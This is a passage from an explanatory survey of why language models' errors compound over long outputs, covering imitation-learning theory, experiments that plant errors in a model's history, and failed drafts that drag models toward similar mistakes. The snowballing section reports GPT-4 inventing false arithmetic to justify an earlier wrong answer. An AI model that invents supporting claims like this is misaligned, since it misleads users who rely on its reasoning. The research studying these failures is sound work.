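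In Walker2d the learner's shortfall hardly changed as runs got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues suggested that this was because longer runs contain more training examples. In both tasks a long run mostly repeats the same activity, which suits the theory well.

The test closest to language gave a less clear result. A small transformer learned from another one to complete strings with three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order. With the number of training strings fixed, the learner's shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues argued that longer strings require a more complex expert, and therefore a larger class of models. They showed that the size of the expert's parameters, a rough indicator of complexity, also rose with length. A car-driving task showed the same pattern more weakly. This explanation is consistent with the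 theory, but the correlation is weak support for it. Many long writing and programming tasks also get harder as they get longer, so the bracket test may be a better guide to them than the walking test.

### When no available model matches the expert

All of this assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. The opposite case is misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that next-token prediction can then choose a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is larger than that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to length. (They and most later authors write *H* for the length that this section calls *T*.)

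A simplified version of one of their constructions shows how. Each prompt is ordinary, X or Y. The correct answer is a row of *T* tokens, all "a" for ordinary and X prompts and all "b" for Y prompts. Training can choose between only two models. Model A is perfect except on Y prompts, where it gives the correct token a probability of 1/10 at each position. Model B is perfect except on X prompts, where it gets the first token wrong one time in five and the rest right. Y prompts make up 0.1% of all prompts, and X prompts make up 0.2% times *T*.

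| Length *T* | Share of X prompts | Average penalty, A | Average penalty, B | Wrong answers, A | Wrong answers, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 400 | 80% | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.1% | 16% |

Model B has the lower penalty in every row, so training selects B. But B gives 4 times as many wrong answers as A at length 10, 40 times as many at length 100 and 160 times as many at length 400. More data would not help, because these are the exact averages.

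This happens because the logarithmic loss adds up over tokens. On a Y prompt, A has a loss of 2.3 on each of the *T* tokens, although the user gets only one bad answer. B has a loss of 0.22 on its one doubtful token. Minimizing the loss therefore sacrifices many common answers to avoid a few rare ones that are wrong at every position.

No mistake in this example leads to another. B makes a mistake at the first token or not at all, and A is equally bad at every position of a Y answer. The loss grows with length even though the model's own prefixes do no harm, so the growth isn't due to exposure bias. A developer who sees quality fall with length can't tell from that alone whether exposure bias is responsible.

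### The next-token prediction barrier

Rohatgi and colleagues then found that a better training method could, in principle, avoid the loss. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares models in pairs by the probability they give to each whole sequence, and it limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example at length 100, X prompts favor A only slightly, with a weight of about 0.06 each, but they are common enough to add up to 0.011. Y prompts favor B strongly but add up to only 0.001, so the ρ-estimator chooses A. It gets within a constant factor of the best model at any length, but it has to compare each model against all its rivals, which makes it impractical for a large network.

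The "next-token prediction barrier" is a limit on training methods that add up a separate loss for each position. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any such method can produce a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor proportional to *T*, even with unlimited data. The same holds for some methods that query the expert. The better model in their proof also writes one token at a time, so the barrier is in finding that model, not in what a next-token predictor can express.

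Their proof has two limitations. It uses models with separate parameters at each position, unlike a transformer, and its best model is only 2^(−*T*) away from the expert, where *T* is the sequence length. At length 100, even a hundred times that distance is too small to notice. The example with A and B does not have this second limitation, but it applies only to the ordinary logarithmic loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues also showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor far below the barrier, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve an intermediate factor, such as the square root of *T*.

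*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for models of this simple kind with only two possible tokens. Its algorithm reduces the factor from the order of *T* to the order of √*T* by giving less weight to the few training sequences that would otherwise change the parameters most. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, the factor is roughly 100 instead of 10,000. The paper also proves that, if certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm that must return a single model from the class can do better in general. It is not yet known whether anything similar works for a transformer, which also learns its features.

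Jiang and colleagues give a less artificial example than the row of identical tokens. One prompt in *T* calls for a row of ones, and all others call for fair coin flips. A single parameter between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the model favours ones, with a much stronger effect on the rare prompt. At 0 the model is perfect on the coin flips and fails only on the rare prompt, but maximum likelihood sets the parameter to 1. With *T* = 10,000, each coin flip then comes up one with a probability of 50.25%. This bias is negligible in a single token, but over 10,000 tokens it adds about 25 ones to an expected 5,000, when chance alone makes the count vary by about 50. The model gains nothing useful from it, since it still almost never writes 10,000 ones in a row.

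Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth with length comes from the choice of distance. When error is measured by KL divergence over whole sequences instead of Hellinger distance, maximum likelihood gets within a constant factor of the best model at any length. Length then affects only the part of the error that comes from limited data, which grows in proportion to *T* but shrinks as the data grows. The mathematics is right, but maximum likelihood does well by this measure because it minimizes KL divergence. In the table above, B is the better model by KL divergence but still gives 40 times as many wrong answers at length 100. Hellinger distance is therefore more useful for anyone who cares about the share of good outputs.

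### Which assumption do language models violate?

Language models share parameters across positions and train with the logarithmic loss, so they meet two of the conditions of the length-free bound. They violate the remaining condition, that some setting of the parameters matches the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues give two reasons: a model of limited size cannot capture the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small student cannot reproduce a much larger teacher. The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show how much this mismatch increases error in practice.

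In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), Zhang, Gai and colleagues tested the assumption on language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a base model with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles or math problems and used the improved model as the expert. The student started from the same base model, which guaranteed that it could match the expert. With ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's solutions, the student did match it, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the student learned school math from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems, ordinary fine-tuning left it much less accurate than its teacher.

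Zhang, Gai and colleagues see no sign of accumulating error in the first case and blame misspecification for the second. They also prove that misspecification can hurt a learner that makes only one decision, where errors cannot accumulate. However, their experiment does not separate the effect of a teacher that the student cannot match from that of a teacher that merely writes differently. An expert trained from the student's own base model writes much like the student, so the student's own prefixes are close to those it trained on. Exposure bias, like misspecification, would therefore be small in the first case.

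Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, point to earlier work in which on-policy distillation beat fine-tuning even when teacher and student had the same architecture, so misspecification could not be the reason. They attribute the advantage to the teacher's mistakes. In their model, the teacher takes a random wrong action with some probability at each step, and the student aims to do as well as the teacher would without these errors. If the teacher errs at 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of its 100-step runs are error-free. They proved that a student trained only on recorded runs may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with length, while one that can query the noisy teacher at the states it reaches itself needs an amount that grows at most with the square of the length.

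They tested this on sums of 31 numbers, with a teacher that was wrong at 20% of steps, and on school math, with a teacher sampling at temperature 4. Students that learned on their own outputs did far better than those that learned from recorded runs. With a clean teacher, the two methods did about equally well, consistent with the result of Zhang, Gai and colleagues. A teacher sampling at temperature 4 is much more erratic than one in normal use, so we can infer little about ordinary distillation from the size of the advantage.

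Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, built on Foster and colleagues' two-step task to give another reason why asking the expert helps. They showed that a student who can question the expert only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the reward to expect after each action if the expert continues from there. This can be much simpler than copying the expert. When several next tokens are equally good, for example, the student doesn't need to learn how often the expert picks each one. Viano and colleagues also proved that being able to represent the value function is not enough in general if the student has only recorded runs. On simulated control tasks, their method did better than both behavior cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's.

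## Self-conditioning: the experiment that planted errors in a model's history

Self-conditioning is a claim about cause and effect: a model is more likely to make an error because its context contains its own earlier errors. A test has to compare the same model at the same step, with the same amount of text before it, and change only how many of the earlier answers are wrong. Write *A*(*t*, *q*) for accuracy at turn *t* when a share *q* of the earlier answers is wrong, and *A*(1) for accuracy at the first turn. The loss of accuracy since the first turn then splits into two parts:

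$$A(1) - A(t,q) = [A(1) - A(t,0)] + [A(t,0) - A(t,q)]$$

The experiment separates two causes of lost accuracy. Long-context degradation is the loss that comes with length even when everything in the context is correct. Self-conditioning is the further loss that occurs when the model's earlier answers contain errors. Suppose a model starts at 100% accuracy, and at turn 100 it scores 90% if its earlier answers are all correct but 60% if half of them are wrong. Length then accounts for 10 points of the loss and self-conditioning for 30.

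Exposure bias, by contrast, concerns the difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it writes. A prefix the model wrote can differ from its training text without containing any errors. A model could also self-condition without exposure bias. A web page with three wrong sums is more likely than most to contain a fourth, so even a model that had learned the distribution of web text perfectly would assign a higher probability to errors after earlier errors.

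### Loops and snowballs

Researchers had studied two related effects before self-conditioning had a name. One was the repetition loop, which accounted for much of GPT-2's trouble in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how each repeat affects the next. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia, pasted the same sentence into its context up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token. After one earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. The probability kept rising with further repeats until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

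The effect can be very large. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small agents also become more likely to repeat a call that has just failed, and that a second failure of the same call strengthens the effect by 3.33 on a natural-log scale, a factor of about 28. But a repeated sentence need not be false, so a loop does not always show errors causing more errors.

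The other effect is hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes false claims to justify an earlier wrong answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before any reasoning, then justified the answer. On average, ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Asked in a new conversation, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

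These errors were therefore not simply gaps in knowledge. The percentages may overstate the models' ability to spot false claims, because every claim in the second round was false and a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim of this kind.

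Errors also cluster in longer factual answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tracked successive claims by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this clustering arises because models get many things wrong on topics they know little about. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, which suggests that the model knew something about the topic, the factor was lower, ranging from 1.08 to 1.71.

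A model can repeat an earlier choice without being influenced by having made it. In a small experiment reported in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on a puzzle in which it repeatedly had to pick one of five equally good paths. Its first choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time. Its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the model never acted on that choice and so it never entered the context. Much of the repetition therefore came from a lasting bias in the model and would have occurred whatever the history contained, so an experimenter has to set the errors by hand to show self-conditioning.

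### A running sum with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), Sinha, Arun and colleagues planted errors in a model's history using a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total.

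A model can fail at a long task because it lacks a fact, chooses a bad plan, or makes a slip in carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues wanted to study only the slips, which they call failures of execution, so the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs and the user's words supply the plan. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers, even over long runs. They had trouble when they had to do both and keep a running total.

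One mistake makes the later totals wrong, as in the first section's running sum. Sinha and colleagues therefore judge each answer by whether it follows correctly from the model's own previous total. They call this step accuracy, or turn accuracy when a turn may contain several steps. The table applies this measure to four words from their example prompt, with invented answers.

| Turn | Word and value | True total | Model's answer | Correct update of the model's last total | Score |
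|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | right |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | **58** | 57 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | −6 | −6 | right |
| 4 | cable, −32 | −39 | −39 | −38 | wrong |

The answer at turn 3 is one too high but counts as right, because the model correctly subtracted 64 from 58. A single slip therefore counts as only one error, so if accuracy falls over a run, the model is making new mistakes. The rule also marks turn 4 wrong, even though the model returns to the true total there.

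Sinha and colleagues first let seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, work through the task with their own answers in the context. All but the smallest were almost perfect at the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which would not happen if the chance of error were the same at every turn. The section "Does a small error rate doom long outputs?" covers the paper's formula linking step accuracy to the length of task a model can finish.

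### Planting the errors

The decline could have come from length or from the accumulated errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. In a healed history, every earlier answer is correct, so any loss of accuracy since the first turn is due to length.

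With a healed history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the loss shrank with size. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect, so the long context barely degraded their accuracy at this length. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. This is the paper's strongest evidence for self-conditioning, because the same models could do the task after a hundred turns of correct history.

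The scoring rule can't explain the decline. A model could lose marks by noticing the wrong totals and adding up all the values again, as at turn 4 in the table, but these models could not have recomputed a sum of a hundred values. Without written reasoning, even the largest of them could not reliably add more than six values in one turn.

Larger models were no less affected by planted errors than smaller ones. The paper's abstract says only that scaling up a model does not reduce self-conditioning, while a figure caption says that it increases it. The abstract's claim is safer, because a large model that scores almost 100% on a healed history can lose more points than a small one whose accuracy has already fallen with length. A larger drop therefore need not mean greater sensitivity to errors. The researchers also ran the largest models only 20 to 50 times each, to limit costs. With 20 runs,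 an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is enough to obscure differences between models, though not a steady fall across several error rates.

With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have this effect. Gemma3 models prompted this way still got worse as errors increased, but this version of the test is hard to run without confounds. If the history leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, Gemma3 stops reasoning. If the history keeps the reasoning and changes only the final answer, the model may respond to the contradiction between them rather than to the error. Sinha and colleagues also used a program to write flawed reasoning that matched the wrong answers, and the decline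 remained. They based their main conclusions on the other tests because such a history can go wrong in too many ways to control.

### Three attempted remedies

Sinha and colleagues had the most success with hiding the errors by limiting Gemma3 12B's context to its most recent turns. The smaller this window was, the longer the model stayed accurate. A smaller window also shortens the context, so the gain may come partly from having less text. The method suits this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. With a window of ten turns, an agent that still needed an instruction from the third turn would eventually lose access to it.

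The researchers also told models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before going on. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the context window filled up sooner and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. Their reasoning often went wrong during the check, sometimes through arithmetic errors in the recalculation.

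The last method was majority voting. Gemma3 12B answered each turn many times without written reasoning, and the most common answer was used. Together, these samples took about as many tokens as one answer with reasoning would. The improvement was marginal. Voting removes errors that differ from sample to sample, but every sample here continued the same history. If that history leads them all to the same mistake, voting will not remove it.

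### Why errors might lead to errors

Sinha and colleagues explain the effect through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The prompt in their experiment opens with a few worked examples for the model to follow. By turn 100, the context also contains 99 answers attributed to the model, and these serve as examples too. If many of them are wrong, the most likely next answer is the one an error-prone writer would give. Larger models are better at recognizing what kind of text they are continuing, which would also explain why increasing model size doesn't reduce the effect.

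The loops fit this account well. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models assign a higher probability to each repetition as a loop goes on. They reproduced the pattern by training a small transformer on data in which only one example in a thousand was an endless loop. These examples were too rare to change how the model normally began, but once it started looping, its context resembled them and it became increasingly likely to keep looping. In the same way, a model might have learned from a small number of error-filled pages how such pages continue.

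If this explanation is right, it shouldn't matter who made the errors. In the experiment, a program produced the planted answers, which then appeared in the model's turns of the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that a model is affected by errors in its own turns, but not that it matters whether the model wrote them. The explanation also implies that errors with a pattern, such as totals that are always one too high, should lead to more errors of the same kind.

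Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why the thinking models are protected from self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which may weaken its tendency to produce whatever best fits the context. Or the protection may come from the software, which deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The researchers read some of the reasoning and saw no references to earlier answers. But if the usual scoring rule applied, the models must still have used the last total, because adding up all the values again would have given the true sum, which counts as wrong after a wrong total.

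The Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off using the same parameters, and they still self-condition when thinking is off. Reinforcement learning has therefore not removed the tendency altogether. Its benefit may appear only when the model writes out its reasoning.

Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One would keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context, including the faulty reasoning behind each planted error. If the thinking models then performed worse, deleting that reasoning had been protecting them. If not, training would be the better explanation. The other experiment would delete the earlier reasoning of a model that had learned to write long reasoning only from a teacher's examples, without reinforcement learning.

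Evidence from 2026 suggests that the first experiment is feasible with Qwen3. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning from earlier turns in 794 tool-use tasks. Success changed by 3.1 percentage points or less in three Qwen3 models, so leaving the reasoning in should not by itself reduce their success much. In Baichuan-M2-32B, a model of similar size, success fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute a checksum through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. At one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer got it exactly right, but success collapsed when the software removed the earlier reasoning. Neither experiment planted errors, but they show that deleting old reasoning is not a general safeguard,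 since some models rely on it to keep track of their work.

### From sums to real tasks, and to newer models

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The running sum has one correct answer at every turn and gives the model no chance to undo a mistake. A coding agent can choose among many actions, follow any of several good plans, and get error messages. The researchers also searched records of failed agent runs for similar behavior (see "What follows the first mistake in recorded agent runs"), but nobody controlled the errors in those runs.

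Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the running-sum intervention on the leading models of 2026. The closest test is in *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), which planted wrong answers in the assistant's turns for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (with thinking on). On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by 37% on average. In smaller open models, it fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong turn and by 24 to 62% after five.

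In these tests, however, the user keeps asking the same question, so the model can fail by repeating an answer already in the conversation. Most errors were of this kind. On hard science questions with ten planted errors, at least 75% of the wrong answers from each of seven small models matched the planted one. In the running-sum task, the correct total changes from turn to turn, so copying explains much less. Nam and colleagues' design is closer to showing a model a failed attempt at the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026), covered in the next section, does this with models that reason at length.

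Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, stayed closer to the original design but planted only one error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, kept a ledger in which every line began with a counter. Without a planted error, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one counter value in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' rule would count those later values as right, since the model kept adding 1 correctly. A single wrong value can thus persist without causing new mistakes, at least when the next step is very easy. When each later message began with a reminder of the true value, the model corrected the counter within two steps.

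Serval's other results show that irrelevant text can also do harm. A block of it before each message made the counter fail in all 20 runs, though the text contained no wrong answers. A healed history controls for the length of the model's own record, but an agent in a real run also has to cope with search results and program output unrelated to the current step.

A healed history is harder to define for free text. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models write a controller's radio messages, either after their own earlier messages or after the real ones. Averaged over all prompts, the real history raised one measure of overlap with the real messages by only 0.010, which could be chance. Under one overloaded prompt, though, the models that continued their own messages got worse within ten turns and never recovered, while those given the real history held steady.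 However, the real messages contained wind and pressure readings, which led the models to give similar readings with invented numbers.

Correcting the history can even do harm when an agent's mistake has changed something outside its context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that earlier experiments on self-conditioning had no environment. They had gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continue 319 half-finished tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value. When they rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, while the wrong one was still stored, the models got 44% of the next target values right, compared with 50% when the history was unchanged. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the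 same length. For these agents, the record of the mistake was also a sign that something still needed fixing, whereas in the running sum the total exists only in the history, so correcting it removes the mistake completely.

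## Do models that reason first escape the pull of earlier mistakes?

In the running-sum experiment, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Another group showed failed attempts at hard problems to thinking models, including two from the Qwen3 family, and most of the models became much less accurate. The tests differed in several ways, so the two findings may not contradict each other.

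### Failed drafts in the prompt

Contextual drag is the pull of a failed solution in the prompt toward similar errors, whoever wrote that solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested 11 thinking models on eight tasks: four sets of competition math problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about computer code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. The models first tried each problem from scratch. They then tried it again with one or two failed solutions in the prompt, with instructions to check each one step by step, give a verdict on it, and write a correct solution.

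For each task, Cheng and colleagues used wrong solutions from the three best-performing open models as drafts, leaving out the thinking that had led to them. They kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American math contest, and 653 of 1,362 number puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models tested.

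| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
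| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

With one draft, GPT-5 got one fewer answer right out of 160 on AIME 2024, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy. GPT-5 dropped more on the 2025 contest, from 87.5% to 81.7%. The researchers ran the commercial models only on the math contests to save money, so the results don't show how these models would have done on the other four tasks.

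These losses were measured on ten hard AIME problems, where GPT-OSS-20B scored 51.9% from scratch, compared with 72.7% on all 30. They therefore describe problems near the limit of what these models can do, which are also the problems where a second attempt is most useful. When problems are much too hard for a model, a failed draft can help it. On problems from another contest, HMMT 2024, the weakest model's score rose from 5.1% to 7.4% with one draft and 9.8% with two, presumably because a stronger model's failed draft still contained some useful steps.

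Part of the loss comes from the instruction to check the draft. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.6% from scratch, 20.5% when given a failed draft and told to verify it, and 42.3% when given the same kind of draft without that instruction. Removing the instruction therefore recovered more than half of the loss. Cheng and colleagues note that checking makes responses longer, which can itself reduce accuracy. Other models benefited from checking. Nemotron-32B, for example, scored 49.4% on graduate-level science questions with the instruction and 39.4% without it.

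### Similar solutions, even after rejection

A fall in accuracy could mean that a model is following the draft or only that the extra text distracts it, so Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure resemblance to the draft directly. The player has to make 24 from four whole numbers from 1 to 13, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one tree into the other.

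If the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, a failed draft might be (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which equals 32. Changing the plus to a minus gives a correct solution, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Reaching another correct solution, 7 × 8 − 4 × 8, takes several changes.

Solutions that the models wrote after seeing a failed draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote from scratch, even when the researchers removed the prompt line that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas. As the example shows, a solution can be close to a wrong draft and still be right, so closeness shows that the draft influenced the model but not whether the influence was harmful. Together with the lower scores, though, this closeness suggests that the models often kept the faulty part of the draft as well.

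Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not reliably remove the draft's influence. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that called the draft's answer incorrect several times and warned against copying it. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B recovered more than half of its loss and reached 76.9%, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%. GPT-OSS-120B fell further, from 43.8% to 25.0%, and the warning lowered its score on all four math contests. On one of the multiple-choice tests, five of the six models scored higher with the warning than they had from scratch, perhaps because the warning ruled out one option.

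In runs where the model had itself judged the draft incorrect, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, better than from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9% from scratch. These runs are a favorable sample, because a model that finds the flaw in a draft is probably closer to solving the problem. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore good evidence that spotting an error and escaping its influence are separate abilities, at least in that model.

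### Repeated refinement and partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its last answer and asked for a better one, which is a common way to try to improve a model's answers. Its accuracy declined from round to round. Sampling several answers from scratch and taking the most common one raised accuracy steadily. Such voting had hardly helped in the running-sum experiment because every sample continued the same flawed history instead of starting fresh.

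Cleaning up the draft first helps to some extent. In one version, the model wrote a general plan for the problem and then kept only the correct and useful steps of the draft. This raised Nemotron-32B's score on HMMT 2025 from 65.5% to 92.0%, above the 80.4% it had scored from scratch. On the science questions, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 35.7% to 54.9%, still below the 58.2% it had scored from scratch. Some of the gain may come from the plan, which is partly a fresh attempt at the problem. Asking the model to revise the draft worked less well, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the science questions from 34.2% to 27.0%. Either method at least doubles the compute needed for an answer.

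Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to reject failed drafts and start over. For each of 40,000 problems with failed drafts, they joined two pieces of the model's own writing, a correct rejection of the draft and a solution from scratch that never mentions it. They used another 40,000 examples to teach the model to adopt correct drafts. Training raised the model's score with one failed draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, which normally improve accuracy a great deal.

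### Wrong answers without an argument

A model given a draft might follow its whole chain of reasoning or just its answer. In most of the tests by Nam and colleagues, described in part in the previous section, the planted error was an answer without reasoning. They use the term "pigeonholing" for the way text in the context narrows a model to a few answers, right or wrong. On the shape problems, a wrong answer suggested by the user reduced the accuracy of the three commercial models by 39%, about as much as wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns did. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, and its accuracy fell too. A modest amount of thinking therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from a wrong answer to the same question, even when that answer comes without reasoning.

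The models' replies also converged when there was no error to copy. On real users' open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 tries. After one of its replies had appeared five times in the conversation, the average fell to 8, and for some questions it wrote the same reply every time. GPT-4.1's average hardly changed. So the pull of earlier text is broader than self-conditioning. It does harm when the earlier text is wrong or when the user wanted variety.

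Nam and colleagues then trained three small models to resist planted errors. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and put wrong answers in the training prompts, either as a user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier replies. Averaged over models and tests, accuracy on prompts with planted errors was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the errors were in the assistant's turns, and 60% higher when they came from the user.

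The results varied widely across models and tests. With three planted mistakes, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, scored 3.5% on hard science questions before training, 4.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 33.8% after training with errors. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the untrained model was copying the planted answer almost every time, and training with errors mostly stopped this. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on science and general knowledge, but a lot on questions about people's beliefs and motives. The 60% figure is also partly due to a weak baseline. On one test, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced one model's accuracy from 71.6% to 14.4% when a user suggested a wrong answer.

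The benefit did not carry over reliably when a model repeatedly attempted the same problem. Nam and colleagues explain that their training restores the ability a model had before it saw the errors. Planted errors can appear in problems the model would otherwise solve, but its own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard, and training it to ignore them doesn't make those problems easier.

### Leaving out the model's replies

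If earlier replies can mislead a model, developers could leave them out. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations between people and chatbots. They ran three open thinking models and GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the new replies. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, the new replies were often as good as those written with the full record, or better. Quality fell slightly when a placeholder replaced each earlier reply, and sharply when the user's earlier messages were removed too.

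In the main test, the earlier replies came from recorded conversations, so the tested models were mostly reading another system's words. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model continued its own replies, and leaving those replies out often worked about as well as keeping them. One reason is that much of a conversation doesn't depend on the model's earlier replies. Users could have asked 36% of the follow-up questions without any of the earlier conversation.

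Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts and habits of style that carry over from earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for code that used one plotting method and later asked for a different one. The model kept a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. A language model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found pollution in 104 of them (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. The most common type was a reply that stuck to the content or style of an earlier one after the user had asked for something else.

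To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mistake cannot carry over from a removed reply, and some of the cases would probably have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. A test on school math problems, in which the user supplies the details a few at a time, is more informative because the problems have correct answers. In that test, accuracy partly recovered when the model could not see its earlier replies.

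### Why the running sum gave a different result

Much of the contradiction comes from how the two tasks are scored. In the running-sum task, a model gets full marks if it accepts every earlier mistake and then adds correctly, whereas a model that accepts the mistake in a failed draft gets the problem wrong. The running-sum result therefore shows that earlier mistakes don't cause thinking models to make new ones, but not that the models notice or reject the old ones.

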